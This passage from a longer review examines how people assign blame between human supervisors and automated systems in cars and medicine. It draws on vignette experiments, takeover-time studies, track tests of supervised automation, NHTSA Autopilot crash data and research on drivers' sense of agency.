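The cars in the stories have a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who monitors the first and should step in after an error. Either driver can be a person or a machine. When a machine drives and a person monitors, the arrangement resembles Tesla's Autopilot. Toyota's Guardian reverses the roles, so a person drives and the software can override them. In each story, the car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways.

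In a *bad intervention*, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. Only the secondary driver has made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver far more, by 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second. It made no reliable difference whether that driver was human or machine, so people are evidently willing to blame a machine when it alone is clearly at fault. In the first study, software that wrongly took the wheel from a careful human received a blame score of about 83, and the human about 21.

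In a *missed intervention*, the primary driver stays on a course that will kill the pedestrian and the secondary driver does not swerve away. Both have failed, and here the human received more blame in all five studies:

| Study | Participants | Story | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Plain text | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Plain text | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
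| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

The difference seems to come from people blaming the machine less when a human oversees it. In the first study, the primary machine's blame score was 68 when another machine monitored it and 57 when a human did, although it made the same mistake. In the second study, the software's blame score was 76 in a fully automated car and 60 in a car with a human supervisor, although the software behaved the same way in both.

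An earlier version of the work, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), reports that participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, which suggests that they did not expect less of the machine. These ratings also did not explain the blame. The later paper leaves the cause open. It mentions research suggesting that people find a voluntary act a better explanation of an event than a physical cause, but nobody knows whether people see what a car's software does as a voluntary act or a physical cause.

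Awad and colleagues infer that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers when both the driver and the car fail, and that safety standards should therefore come from federal law. The result from the representative sample only weakly supports this. The gap of 2.6 points is statistically detectable but small, since ordinary Americans gave the human about 69 and the machine or its maker about 66. The fourth study had used the same mock articles and found a gap four times as large among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The choice of participants evidently affects the results a great deal, and Beckers and colleagues also recruited online, with a median age of 25.

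Robyn scored more than 50 points above the car and its maker, whereas Awad's supervising drivers scored at most 17 or 18 points above theirs. The takeover request may explain much of this difference. A missed intervention is close to a silent failure, but Robyn's car issued a request, so whatever happened afterward looked like Robyn's doing. This is only a conjecture, because the experiments also differ in other ways. If it is correct, a late warning can protect the manufacturer's reputation without giving the driver enough time to act, much as the rules for certifying autopilots do in Elish's account.

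### Blame after a handover

Avery studied handovers in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022). The participants were Americans eligible for jury service. In the first study, thirty of them each read sixteen crash reports in which the software had told the driver to take over before the accident. They rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning both equally.

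The average was 12.5, and no report had an average above 28. The reports differed in how often the driver normally got to drive, whether the problem was slight congestion or torrential rain, and whether the driver had held the wheel for moments or for more than half an hour. Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers for thirty new participants, and with the company behind it for another thirty. Both groups still chose the human, with averages of 12.5 and 15.4.

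Avery calls this "fumble bias", after a ball dropped as it changes hands. The name implies that the judgments are wrong, but for some of the reports they probably weren't. A driver who has been in control for half an hour in light traffic is the obvious person to hold responsible for a crash. Participants also read at the start that the AI had proven itself in testing and on real roads, which is a favorable description. The better evidence of unfairness is that averages stayed low even for reports in which an out-of-practice driver received control of the car moments before the crash.

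Another 35 people each read one report and answered fourteen questions about fault, blame, legal liability and *proximate cause*, the lawyers' term for a cause close enough to the harm to make someone liable. Their answers were nearly the same whichever term Avery used, which suggests jurors might not distinguish between these concepts, even though judges ask them to. But 35 people are too few to reveal subtle differences, and someone who answers many similar questions may repeat an answer.

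These studies don't show that the driver was blamed because the other party was a machine. People may blame whoever receives a task last for what happens next. Avery tested this in a different setting, with 130 new participants. An adviser recommends bail of $40,000 for a young Black man, where $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agrees. The man can't pay and stays in jail until the charges are dropped, and auditors later suspect racial bias. Half the participants were told the adviser was an AI, and the rest were told it was a human expert. On the same kind of scale, with the judge at 0, the average rating was closer to the judge when the adviser was an AI (37.6) than when it was human (46.8).

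The AI's involvement thus raised the judge's share of the fault by about nine points, a much smaller effect than the crash studies might suggest. Avery explains the effect by moral capacity. Participants rated the judge's capacity for moral judgment at 63, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and parties with higher ratings tended to receive more of the fault. On this account, people look for someone who can be guilty, and the operator is the nearest such person. Avery thinks this fits the results better than Elish's suggestion that blaming the operator protects the technological system, because these participants had no reason to protect a bail algorithm. The two ideas are compatible, though, since Elish allows that the protection can be unintentional.

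### Experiments in which people blame the machine as much or more

Other researchers have found no bias against the human. In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave participants scenarios in which a person and a machine both contributed to a harmful outcome in driving, medicine or military decisions. Participants put more blame on whichever had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more they blamed either one, the less they blamed the other.

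The human and the machine in these stories act independently, and neither supervises the other, which is probably why the result differs from Awad's. A supervisor's job includes catching the machine's mistakes, so a machine's error that goes uncorrected is also an error by the supervisor. The software in a partly automated car has no similar duty to make sure that the driver supervises well. Participants who always blamed each party for the norms it broke could therefore treat independent actors equally and still blame supervisors more. Awad's cases with two human drivers, or two machines, keep the supervisory arrangement but remove the difference between human and machine. Participants blamed the machine more when no human shared the car, so blame for broken norms can't be the whole explanation.

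The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes experiments by Peng Liu and a co-author in which participants read about a semi-automated car crash caused by either the automation or the human driver. Participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than a human who caused a comparable crash. They also judged the automation's crash more severe and less acceptable, and thought its victim should receive more compensation. These results held whether the victim was injured or killed. The researchers call the pattern *blame attribution asymmetry* and suggest that crashes caused by automation arouse stronger negative feelings, which in turn increase the blame.

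This finding can be consistent with Awad's result for missed interventions, because the two experiments compare different things. Liu's participants judged crashes with one cause, which tested whether a machine's error attracts more blame than a person's. In a missed intervention, both the car and its supervisor err in the same crash. Someone could consistently give 85 points of blame to a car that swerves by itself and 75 to a person who does the same, but give 60 to the car and 75 to the supervisor when the car drives at a pedestrian and the supervisor fails to stop it. Awad's bad interventions are closer to Liu's crashes, and there the machine received only about as much blame as the human, so a disagreement remains. Liu's asymmetry may depend on how strongly a story affects people emotionally.

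The missed intervention is usually the relevant case for a supervising driver. When partial automation makes an error that the driver could in theory have corrected, an accuser can describe the crash as a failure by both the car and the driver. If the car swerved too suddenly for anyone to react, the driver would be better off if the crash were described as the car's error alone.

### A steering wheel makes a difference

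People do sometimes excuse the person in the car. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants shifted responsibility from the driver to the vehicle or its manufacturer; the cars were fully automated and had no wheel, pedals or override button. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found the same tendency with cars and with soldiers who hand their duties to robots. The less the humans were involved in the harm, or the less they knew about the programming that led to it, the more participants blamed the manufacturers and the technology company's executives.

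So people understand that lack of control can be an excuse, at least when the lack is visible, as in a car without a steering wheel. Robyn's car had a wheel, and participants who knew that Robyn was in no state to use it still held Robyn responsible. Participants seem to treat having the technical means to take over as sufficient for responsibility.

Observers assign some responsibility even to people who have no control. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, comparing the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them could control the vehicle, and each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants in both China and South Korea held the driverless car's owner and the driverless taxi's passenger more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger,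 even when the person was not in the car. Participants didn't believe that these two had more control, but expected them to have foreseen what using a driverless vehicle might lead to.

Robyn's critics argued similarly when they pointed to the decision to buy or drive the car. Foreseeability is a legitimate condition for blame, but participants here applied it very broadly. If general knowledge that accidents happen were enough, a taxi passenger should also share the blame for a crash, because passengers know that human drivers sometimes hit people.

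People who would work in automated vehicles may judge the same way. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one Japanese fire station about a future self-driving ambulance whose crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency journey, 21 chose the crew on board, eight the system or its manufacturer and five the fire department. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while it was on. The sample is tiny, and respondents may have assumed that the crew would still have a duty to watch the road. But they were colleagues of the people who would be blamed, so ignorance of the job is unlikely to explain their answers.

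### Radiologists in front of mock jurors

Diagnostic software can detect a problem that the doctor using it misses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged a radiologist accused of malpractice. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. One group read nothing about AI, and four others received different information about it. Participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the problem than when the AI had found it.

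The same team then kept the AI's finding constant and changed how the radiologist worked. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. The radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or read it first without the AI and then again with it. Nearly 75% of participants said the radiologist who read it once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

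The second reading did not help the patient, since both radiologists made the same mistake with the same consequences. Participants evidently cared about how careful the radiologist had been as well as about the result, though the study did not examine their reasons. By contrast, Robyn's full attention reduced blame modestly at most. One difference is that a lawyer can point to a second reading as a definite act, while attention leaves little trace. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI itself misses the abnormality, which would be a closer parallel to a car that fails silently.

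Experts may not judge very differently from laypeople. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. The comparison matters because American juries consist of laypeople, while German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose. They then rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

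When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. The averages were 5.45 and 4.74 for the Americans, and 6.03 and 5.31 for the German physicians. Rejecting a standard dose also departs from normal practice, which might by itself explain the lower rating. But the Americans and the physicians rated a nonstandard dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. German laypeople did not clearly distinguish between these two cases.

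Agreeing with the machine offers some protection from blame in medicine. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers in the radiology studies, warns that radiologists now have an incentive not to disagree with AI, which can lead to more unnecessary scans and follow-up tests. Robyn, however, was blamed for failing to take over from a machine. Participants in both settings knew the outcome from the start, but an operator has to decide whether to trust the system without knowing it.

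### From stories to real judgments

People may judge a real crash differently from a written one. Awad and colleagues point out that the large differences earlier research found between hypothetical and real situations mostly concerned what participants would do themselves. Judging a stranger's conduct is much the same whether or not the stranger exists. This is a fair reason to take the ratings seriously, but it applies only to a reader's first reaction. The public also hears about a victim's family, reads opinion pieces and learns what the manufacturer has promised. Jurors hear both sides and discuss the evidence with one another, which no participant in these experiments did, so real verdicts have to be studied separately.

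Familiarity with partly automated cars may also change people's answers. Of the 250 people Beckers and colleagues recruited, 137 never drove such a car and 64 rarely did. Someone who has noticed their own mind wandering while using one might be more forgiving of the driver, or might think they would have coped. About half of new cars have such systems, so many more jurors will soon have experience with them.

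Vignettes are better at showing which details affect blame than at measuring how much people assign. Awad's mock articles produced very different gaps in two samples, and a scale that divides a fixed total of blame between the parties gives different numbers from separate scales. These results therefore don't justify telling a court that the public considers drivers 78% responsible. A safer conclusion is that people who supervise a machine tend to receive at least as much blame as the machine when both fail, and that a visible lack of control excuses them more readily than a lapse of attention does.

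### Telling people about human limits

If observers blame operators because they don't know how poorly people supervise machines, explaining this should reduce the blame. Avery tested this with the bail story and eighty participants, half of whom also read about research showing that handovers put the person who receives the task at a disadvantage. The average rating was 38.3 among participants who did not read about the research, which again put more of the blame on the judge. Among those who did, it was 49.4, almost exactly the point at which the judge and the AI share the fault equally.

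The result is encouraging, but with only forty people in each group, the difference was barely significant. The text also stated bluntly that handovers set people up for failure, which a judge might not allow in jury instructions. Judges also have time to read a file, unlike a driver who has seconds to turn a wheel.

A test closer to driving found no such effect. Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, first analysed public comments on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was distracted. Some commenters thought anyone would become bored and inattentive in that seat, while others thought the driver could have stayed alert. The researchers then ran a vignette experiment that presented the lapse as either inevitable or avoidable, but this framing made no significant difference to the responsibility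 participants assigned. The driver's role did matter. Participants held a professional test driver more responsible than the manufacturer, but an ordinary driver and the manufacturer equally responsible.

The two experiments differ in setting and probably in how forceful the explanation was, so it remains unclear whether an explanation can reduce blame on drivers. Information about the machine's limits might also reduce blame. In the radiology research, according to Penn State, participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A doctor has good reason to doubt an AI that raises many false alarms. For a driver, the same kind of information could increase blame, because the driver should have watched a car more closely if it was known to make mistakes.

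Information about human limits carries a similar risk. Answers varied more in Avery's informed group than in the uninformed group, and Avery suggests that some participants may have blamed the judge more after learning how badly people perform after a handover. A driver who has read the same research before setting off also can't claim ignorance of those limits.

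## Driving studies: whether a supervising driver can step in

The case for excusing a supervising driver depends on the factual claim that people supervising automation are less able to respond to a hazard than people who are driving. If this were false, the driver at the roadworks would have no better excuse than someone driving manually who hit a barrier while thinking about work.

### From inattention to a late swerve

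The decline begins with vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Drivers who steer have to look at the road every few seconds because the car would otherwise drift, but when the automation steers, they can look away without any immediate consequence. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) cites what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation, that the more capable the system is, the less attention its supervisor pays and the less able they are to resume control.

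Drivers who watch less also lose awareness of the situation. Psychologists divide this awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver can keep the first and lose the other two, for example by seeing that the lane has moved without realising that the software will follow the old markings.

When a hazard appears, the driver has to look at it, understand that the car won't deal with it, choose between braking and steering, get hands and feet into position, and act. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 31 metres for every second this takes.

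### How long a takeover takes

*Takeover time* runs from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average of 2.72 seconds. Stopping the car takes longer. The distance it needs is

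*distance = v × t + v² / 2a*

where v is the speed, t the takeover time and a the deceleration. At 110 km/h, the average driver travels 83 metres before doing anything. Firm braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, adds 67 metres. This driver therefore needs to see the hazard, or receive a warning, about 150 metres ahead, which is five seconds away at that speed. Swerving can take less room if the next lane is free.

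Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and individual drivers within each condition varied too. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so drivers had no reason to hurry. Takeover times therefore partly reflect how quickly people choose to respond, as well as how quickly they can. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, in which time a car at 110 km/h travels 41 metres.

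Drivers responded faster at Level 2, where they were supposed to be watching the road, than at higher levels (2.14 seconds against 2.80). In experiments that compared conditions with and without a takeover request, the request cut response time by an average of 0.58 seconds. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger reduction of 64.7%, so the evidence supports a benefit but leaves its size uncertain.

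Drivers on ordinary trips may be slower to take over than these averages suggest. Participants were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, but a real driver may meet a particular failure only once. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so an average can leave out the worst cases. However, Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel, an advantage the driver at the roadworks had.

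Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Pipkorn explains that simulators usually get the direction of a difference right but can get its size wrong, partly because participants know they can't be hurt. Many simulator experiments also issued the takeover request just as the obstacle appeared. Participants then had to put down what they were doing and find the wheel, while the comparison group, who were driving manually, could respond at once. Some of the apparent effect of automation on drivers' responses may be the time this preparation takes. The delay is still a problem for a driver who has to respond immediately, but an earlier warning could allow time for it.

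Simulators are therefore more useful for comparing supervision with ordinary driving than for deciding whether a particular driver had enough time. In the recent study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, participants began their first relevant manoeuvre later when supervising than when driving, and came closer in time to a collision. Most of them had anticipated the hazards when they drove manually.

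### Crashing with eyes on the road

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg tested on a track whether supervising drivers can step in. Participants supervised a Volvo that seemed to steer and control its speed almost perfectly, but someone in the back seat was simulating the automation. After 30 minutes behind another car, at no more than 70 km/h, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give any warning.

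The researchers told all 76 drivers to supervise continuously and explained that the system might not handle objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too much received reminders. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos to find out why. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so at least 20 of the 21 who crashed were looking ahead. Of those 21, 14 had a hand on the wheel by the time of impact, but only 11 had started to steer and none had braked. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference: 9 of 30 crashed with the rule and 12 of 46 without it.

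Most drivers noticed something well before they reached the object. It was briefly visible from a crest eleven seconds away before the car in front hid it again, and the typical driver looked surprised more than seven seconds before reaching it. Drivers who trusted the automation to handle the object looked surprised about as early as those who didn't, but they steered later, typically 1.1 seconds before reaching it instead of 1.9. All the drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

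Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain responds to differences between what it senses and what it has predicted. An obstacle looks larger as the car approaches. Drivers who expect to brake themselves soon treat this growth as a reason to act, while those who expect the car to brake tolerate more of it before acting, because the first moments look the same whether the car is about to brake or has failed to detect the obstacle.

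The driver at the roadworks made much the same mistake, and watching the road doesn't prevent it. However, the drivers on the track reported their trust only after the event, and those who had just hit the inflatable car had an obvious reason to say they trusted the automation. Trust may have caused the late responses, but these answers don't prove it. Inattention probably also contributed, since 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road in the preceding half hour.

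The object might also have been too hard for anyone to avoid. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, tested the same event with 48 other drivers and the inflatable car. Fifteen used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver. The others used simulated automation and could read or use a phone until it issued a takeover request.

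| What the driver was doing | Warning | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising automated steering and speed control | None | 76 | 21 |
| Steering, with adaptive cruise control | None | 15 | 0 |
| Free to do other things | Request 9 seconds before reaching the object | 17 | 0 |
| Free to do other things | Request 18 seconds before reaching the object | 16 | 0 |

The cruise control group is the most useful comparison for judging blame. These fifteen drivers met the same obstacle, also without warning, but they had been steering for half an hour, and all of them avoided it. Of the 30 supervising drivers who met the inflatable car, 8 hit it. If the cruise control drivers had faced the same risk, the chance of all fifteen avoiding it would have been about 1%. The groups come from separate experiments with different instructions, which weakens the comparison, but it is still good evidence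 that supervision itself made the object harder to avoid.

The takeover request gave drivers time to get ready and made clear that the driving was now their job. They had to press two buttons to switch the automation off, and then a voice told them to drive. Both the early and the late request left them time to do this before the car in front moved aside. These results show that a timely warning helps, but not that a real car can give one, because the experimenters knew where the obstacle was and a real car might fail without alerting the driver.

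Pipkorn also describes a test with roadworks. Seventeen drivers received a request five or six seconds before the cones came into view, and all steered through without hitting one. Unlike the driver in the motorway example, they had already practised the route through the cones.

Supervisors may fail more or less often elsewhere than they did on the test track. There was no other traffic, the obstacles were harmless and a researcher sat in the car, which could have made participants less worried or more careful than usual. All the participants worked for Volvo, although not on developing automated driving. The automation was also more reliable than many real systems, and a car that sometimes wanders in its lane may keep its driver more alert. As real systems become more reliable, though, ordinary driving will become more like this experiment.

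### Supervision on public roads

The Chalmers team also took 30 people onto public roads, where each received four takeover requests during an hour's drive. Everyone switched the automation off within ten seconds. According to Pipkorn, drivers responded to 72% of the requests by looking first at the instrument display, where the request appeared, and about 5% switched the automation off without having looked at the road ahead. Drivers' attention to the road did not return to the level of manual driving until 15 seconds after the request. A ten-second warning, such as Drive Pilot gave, can therefore give a driver enough time to take the wheel but not to regain normal attention to the road. No emergency followed these requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reduced attention would have caused crashes.

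*Naturalistic* studies record people using cars over a longer period with less interference. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, followed drivers for six to eight weeks. The researchers advised them to use the automation on interstate motorways whenever they thought it safe, and they did so more than 70% of the time. The cars issued warnings more often as use continued, perhaps because drivers were growing less attentive or because they had started using the system in more difficult conditions. Streetsblog California's *Study drivers more reckless when their cars have more safe AV tech* (2020) reported a similar change in an earlier study, in which participants drove normally at first but later looked away, glanced at phones or took a hand off the wheel more often.

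Most research on where drivers look suggests that they watch the road less when supervising partial automation. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (November 2025) summarises evidence that drivers in hands-off Level 2 cars look around more widely, look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at places that matter for safety. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, likewise note that supervising drivers may look away from the road more. Exceptions include an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues, which found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partly automated driving. The effect probably depends on the driver, the system and how long the driver has used it.

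### What crash records show

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes up to the end of August 2023 that allegedly involved Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. It excluded about half because the records were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, for example on a wet surface. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

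For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

- at least ten seconds in 19 crashes
- five to ten seconds in 40
- two to five seconds in 42
- less than two seconds in 8.

54% of the drivers had at least five seconds, which at 110 km/h is enough for an average takeover and a complete stop. But in 82% of the 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

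NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving. That is probably true of many of them, but vehicle data showing late braking can't prove it. On the Chalmers track, drivers who were looking straight at the obstacle also failed to brake. Some Tesla drivers may likewise have seen the hazard and waited for the car to respond, rather than missing it because they were reading messages.

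Crash files also omit every occasion when a supervising driver spotted a problem and dealt with it. They therefore can't be used to work out how often supervision fails, or whether the same people would have crashed less if they had been driving themselves. The crash records are also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, but airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Kidd (2024), in *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do*, complains of duplicate and unverified reports and notes that more than 80% of the written accounts of crashes with partial automation were redacted as confidential business information.

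NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US crash investigation agency on two collisions involving Ford's BlueCruise, finds that the federal data are probably still not comprehensive. In both collisions, the Ford hit a stationary vehicle that the car ahead had just swerved around. This suggests that a human driver could respond in time, although one of the swerving drivers then lost control, and the car ahead may have blocked the Ford driver's view, as a lead car did on the Chalmers track.

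### Whether the automation prevents crashes overall

Drivers could become worse at stepping in and still crash less if the automation prevented enough of their own mistakes. Insurance data offer a partial check. IIHS, an American safety institute funded by insurers, and its sister organisation HLDI compared claims for cars with and without partial automation (IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's partial automation brought no further reduction, and neither did BMW's system in a similar comparison.

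IIHS doubts that partial automation caused the lower crash rates seen in police reports. Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while those with only collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

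Neither the claims nor the police reports show whether the automation was on, and the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. Emergency features have a stronger record. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports growing crash reductions from features such as automatic emergency braking in Mazdas built between 2015 and 2023. Unlike partial automation, which relies on the driver to step in when it fails, emergency braking acts when the driver doesn't.

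There is little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, although these data don't show that it causes more crashes either. The overall crash rate also can't show what a particular driver could have done. A system might prevent a hundred crashes that inattentive people would have caused and still put a supervising driver in a situation from which few could recover.

### Which failures a driver could have prevented

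Some failures leave even an attentive driver too little time to avoid a crash. At 110 km/h, a car covers 61 metres in two seconds but needs 67 metres to stop under firm braking. If the driver can see an obstacle only two seconds before impact and has no room to swerve, even an instant reaction will not prevent the collision. The eight Autopilot crashes with less than two seconds' visibility come closest to this, though they may have happened at lower speeds. NHTSA says only that an attentive driver could have made such crashes less severe. Blaming the driver for failing to avoid one would be unfair.

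When a car loses grip on a wet road, the driver may also have very little time to respond, because the car usually leaves its lane almost immediately. But NHTSA notes that drivers were using Autopilot in low-grip conditions, outside Tesla's recommendations, so any fault may lie in having switched it on.

An attentive driver could prevent other failures that a supervisor may well miss. On the Chalmers track, every driver who had been steering avoided the obstacle, but more than a quarter of the supervisors hit it. Most supervisors avoided it, so those who crashed are harder to excuse completely, especially as they had received clear instructions. But a maker that knows to expect such failures from a sizeable minority of trained, watching drivers can't reasonably treat each one as a personal lapse. At least part of the fault lies in relying on those drivers to catch the error.

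The 111 accidental override crashes mostly belong here too. If a driver using Autopilot pushed the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but the speed control stayed on, so if the driver didn't notice, nobody was steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined most closely, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. A driver watching carefully should notice the car drifting, but the design made the mistake easy. Other makers' systems that NHTSA tested resumed steering by themselves after the driver's correction.

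Deliberate misuse is easier to judge. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla drivers described working on a laptop and travelling 44 miles without looking up. A driver who is typing and hits something that was visible for ten seconds deserves blame, but that doesn't automatically clear the manufacturer. NHTSA called the misuse of Autopilot foreseeable and found that drivers had crashed while still passing the car's own checks on their engagement.

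## Studies of operators: how responsible they feel

A driver who works on a laptop while the car steers has probably stopped feeling in charge of it. Automation may have caused the driver to feel this way, or it may only have given a careless person the opportunity to do something else. To tell which, researchers have to measure how much in charge drivers feel. One starting point is the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, because people who lack that feeling are less likely to accept responsibility for what happened.

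### Measuring the sense of agency

When asked how much control they felt, people may give the answer they think they should. Researchers can use *intentional binding* as an indirect measure. When someone presses a button that turns on a light, the delay seems shorter than it would if something else had moved their finger. Researchers can ask people to estimate the delay and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

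Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, watched an aircraft follow its route and dealt with other aircraft that got in its way. The computer always detected the conflict. In the least automated setting, the participant then chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to carry it out. In the second setting, the computer chose the heading; in the third, it also dialled it in; and in the fourth, it did all three steps while the participant only watched. After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay.

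Participants' estimates of the delay grew longer with each step of automation. They also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and these ratings fell as the estimates rose. In three of the four settings, participants pressed the same button before the same delays, and only the work beforehand differed. Choosing and preparing an action therefore seem to contribute to the feeling of having caused its effects. A driver who grabs the wheel at the last second may feel little agency over what follows, because the car controlled everything up to that point.

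Part of the decline is accurate, because someone who has only watched a computer avoid a collision did not cause the manoeuvre. A review, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, argues from the time estimates that automation also weakens people's perception of the causal link between an action and its result. But the estimates came from only thirteen people, and automation made no significant difference to them at the shortest delay. A car normally begins to respond to the wheel even sooner than that, so the measure may work poorly for steering.

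*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* reports increasing evidence that automated assistance can strengthen people's sense of agency when they keep acting throughout and the assistance improves their performance. The paper argues that there should be a turning point beyond which further automation weakens that sense. A system that nudges a driver who is still steering might fall before this point, and one that leaves the driver watching might fall beyond it.

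Choice also affects how much agency people feel. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which participants felt the most agency when they had the most options and the least when they had only one. In another, people felt less agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely, and the people giving the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. A driver who hands the steering to a car resembles the person giving the orders, so even a driver who chose to switch the system on can be expected to feel some loss of agency.

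Some of the loss may have nothing to do with machines. People feel less responsible for a task they share, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. *Check the box!* notes that this also happens when people share a task with an automated system. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) tested whether the kind of partner matters, using a version of the dictator game, an experiment about dividing money. Participants made a joint decision with either another person or a machine, and the kind of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt. However, neither partner supervised the other, whereas a driver supervises an automated car.

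### Two ways of sharing a steering wheel

George and colleagues compared two ways for a driver to correct a car that steers itself. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation steer at the same time. A motor turns the wheel towards the automation's planned path, and the driver can feel this and push back. Their combined force determines how the wheel turns.

In *traded control*, either the driver or the automation steers. In this experiment, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, about what a 100-gram weight hanging from the rim would exert. Once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second, the automation gradually resumed steering.

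The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. They wore virtual reality headsets and drove along a rural road with oncoming traffic, overtaking slower vehicles. The car kept to 50 km/h, and participants could only steer. After practising, they completed one manual trial and four in each automated mode, each lasting less than two minutes. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. The motorcyclist's position varied, so participants could not learn where the failure would happen.

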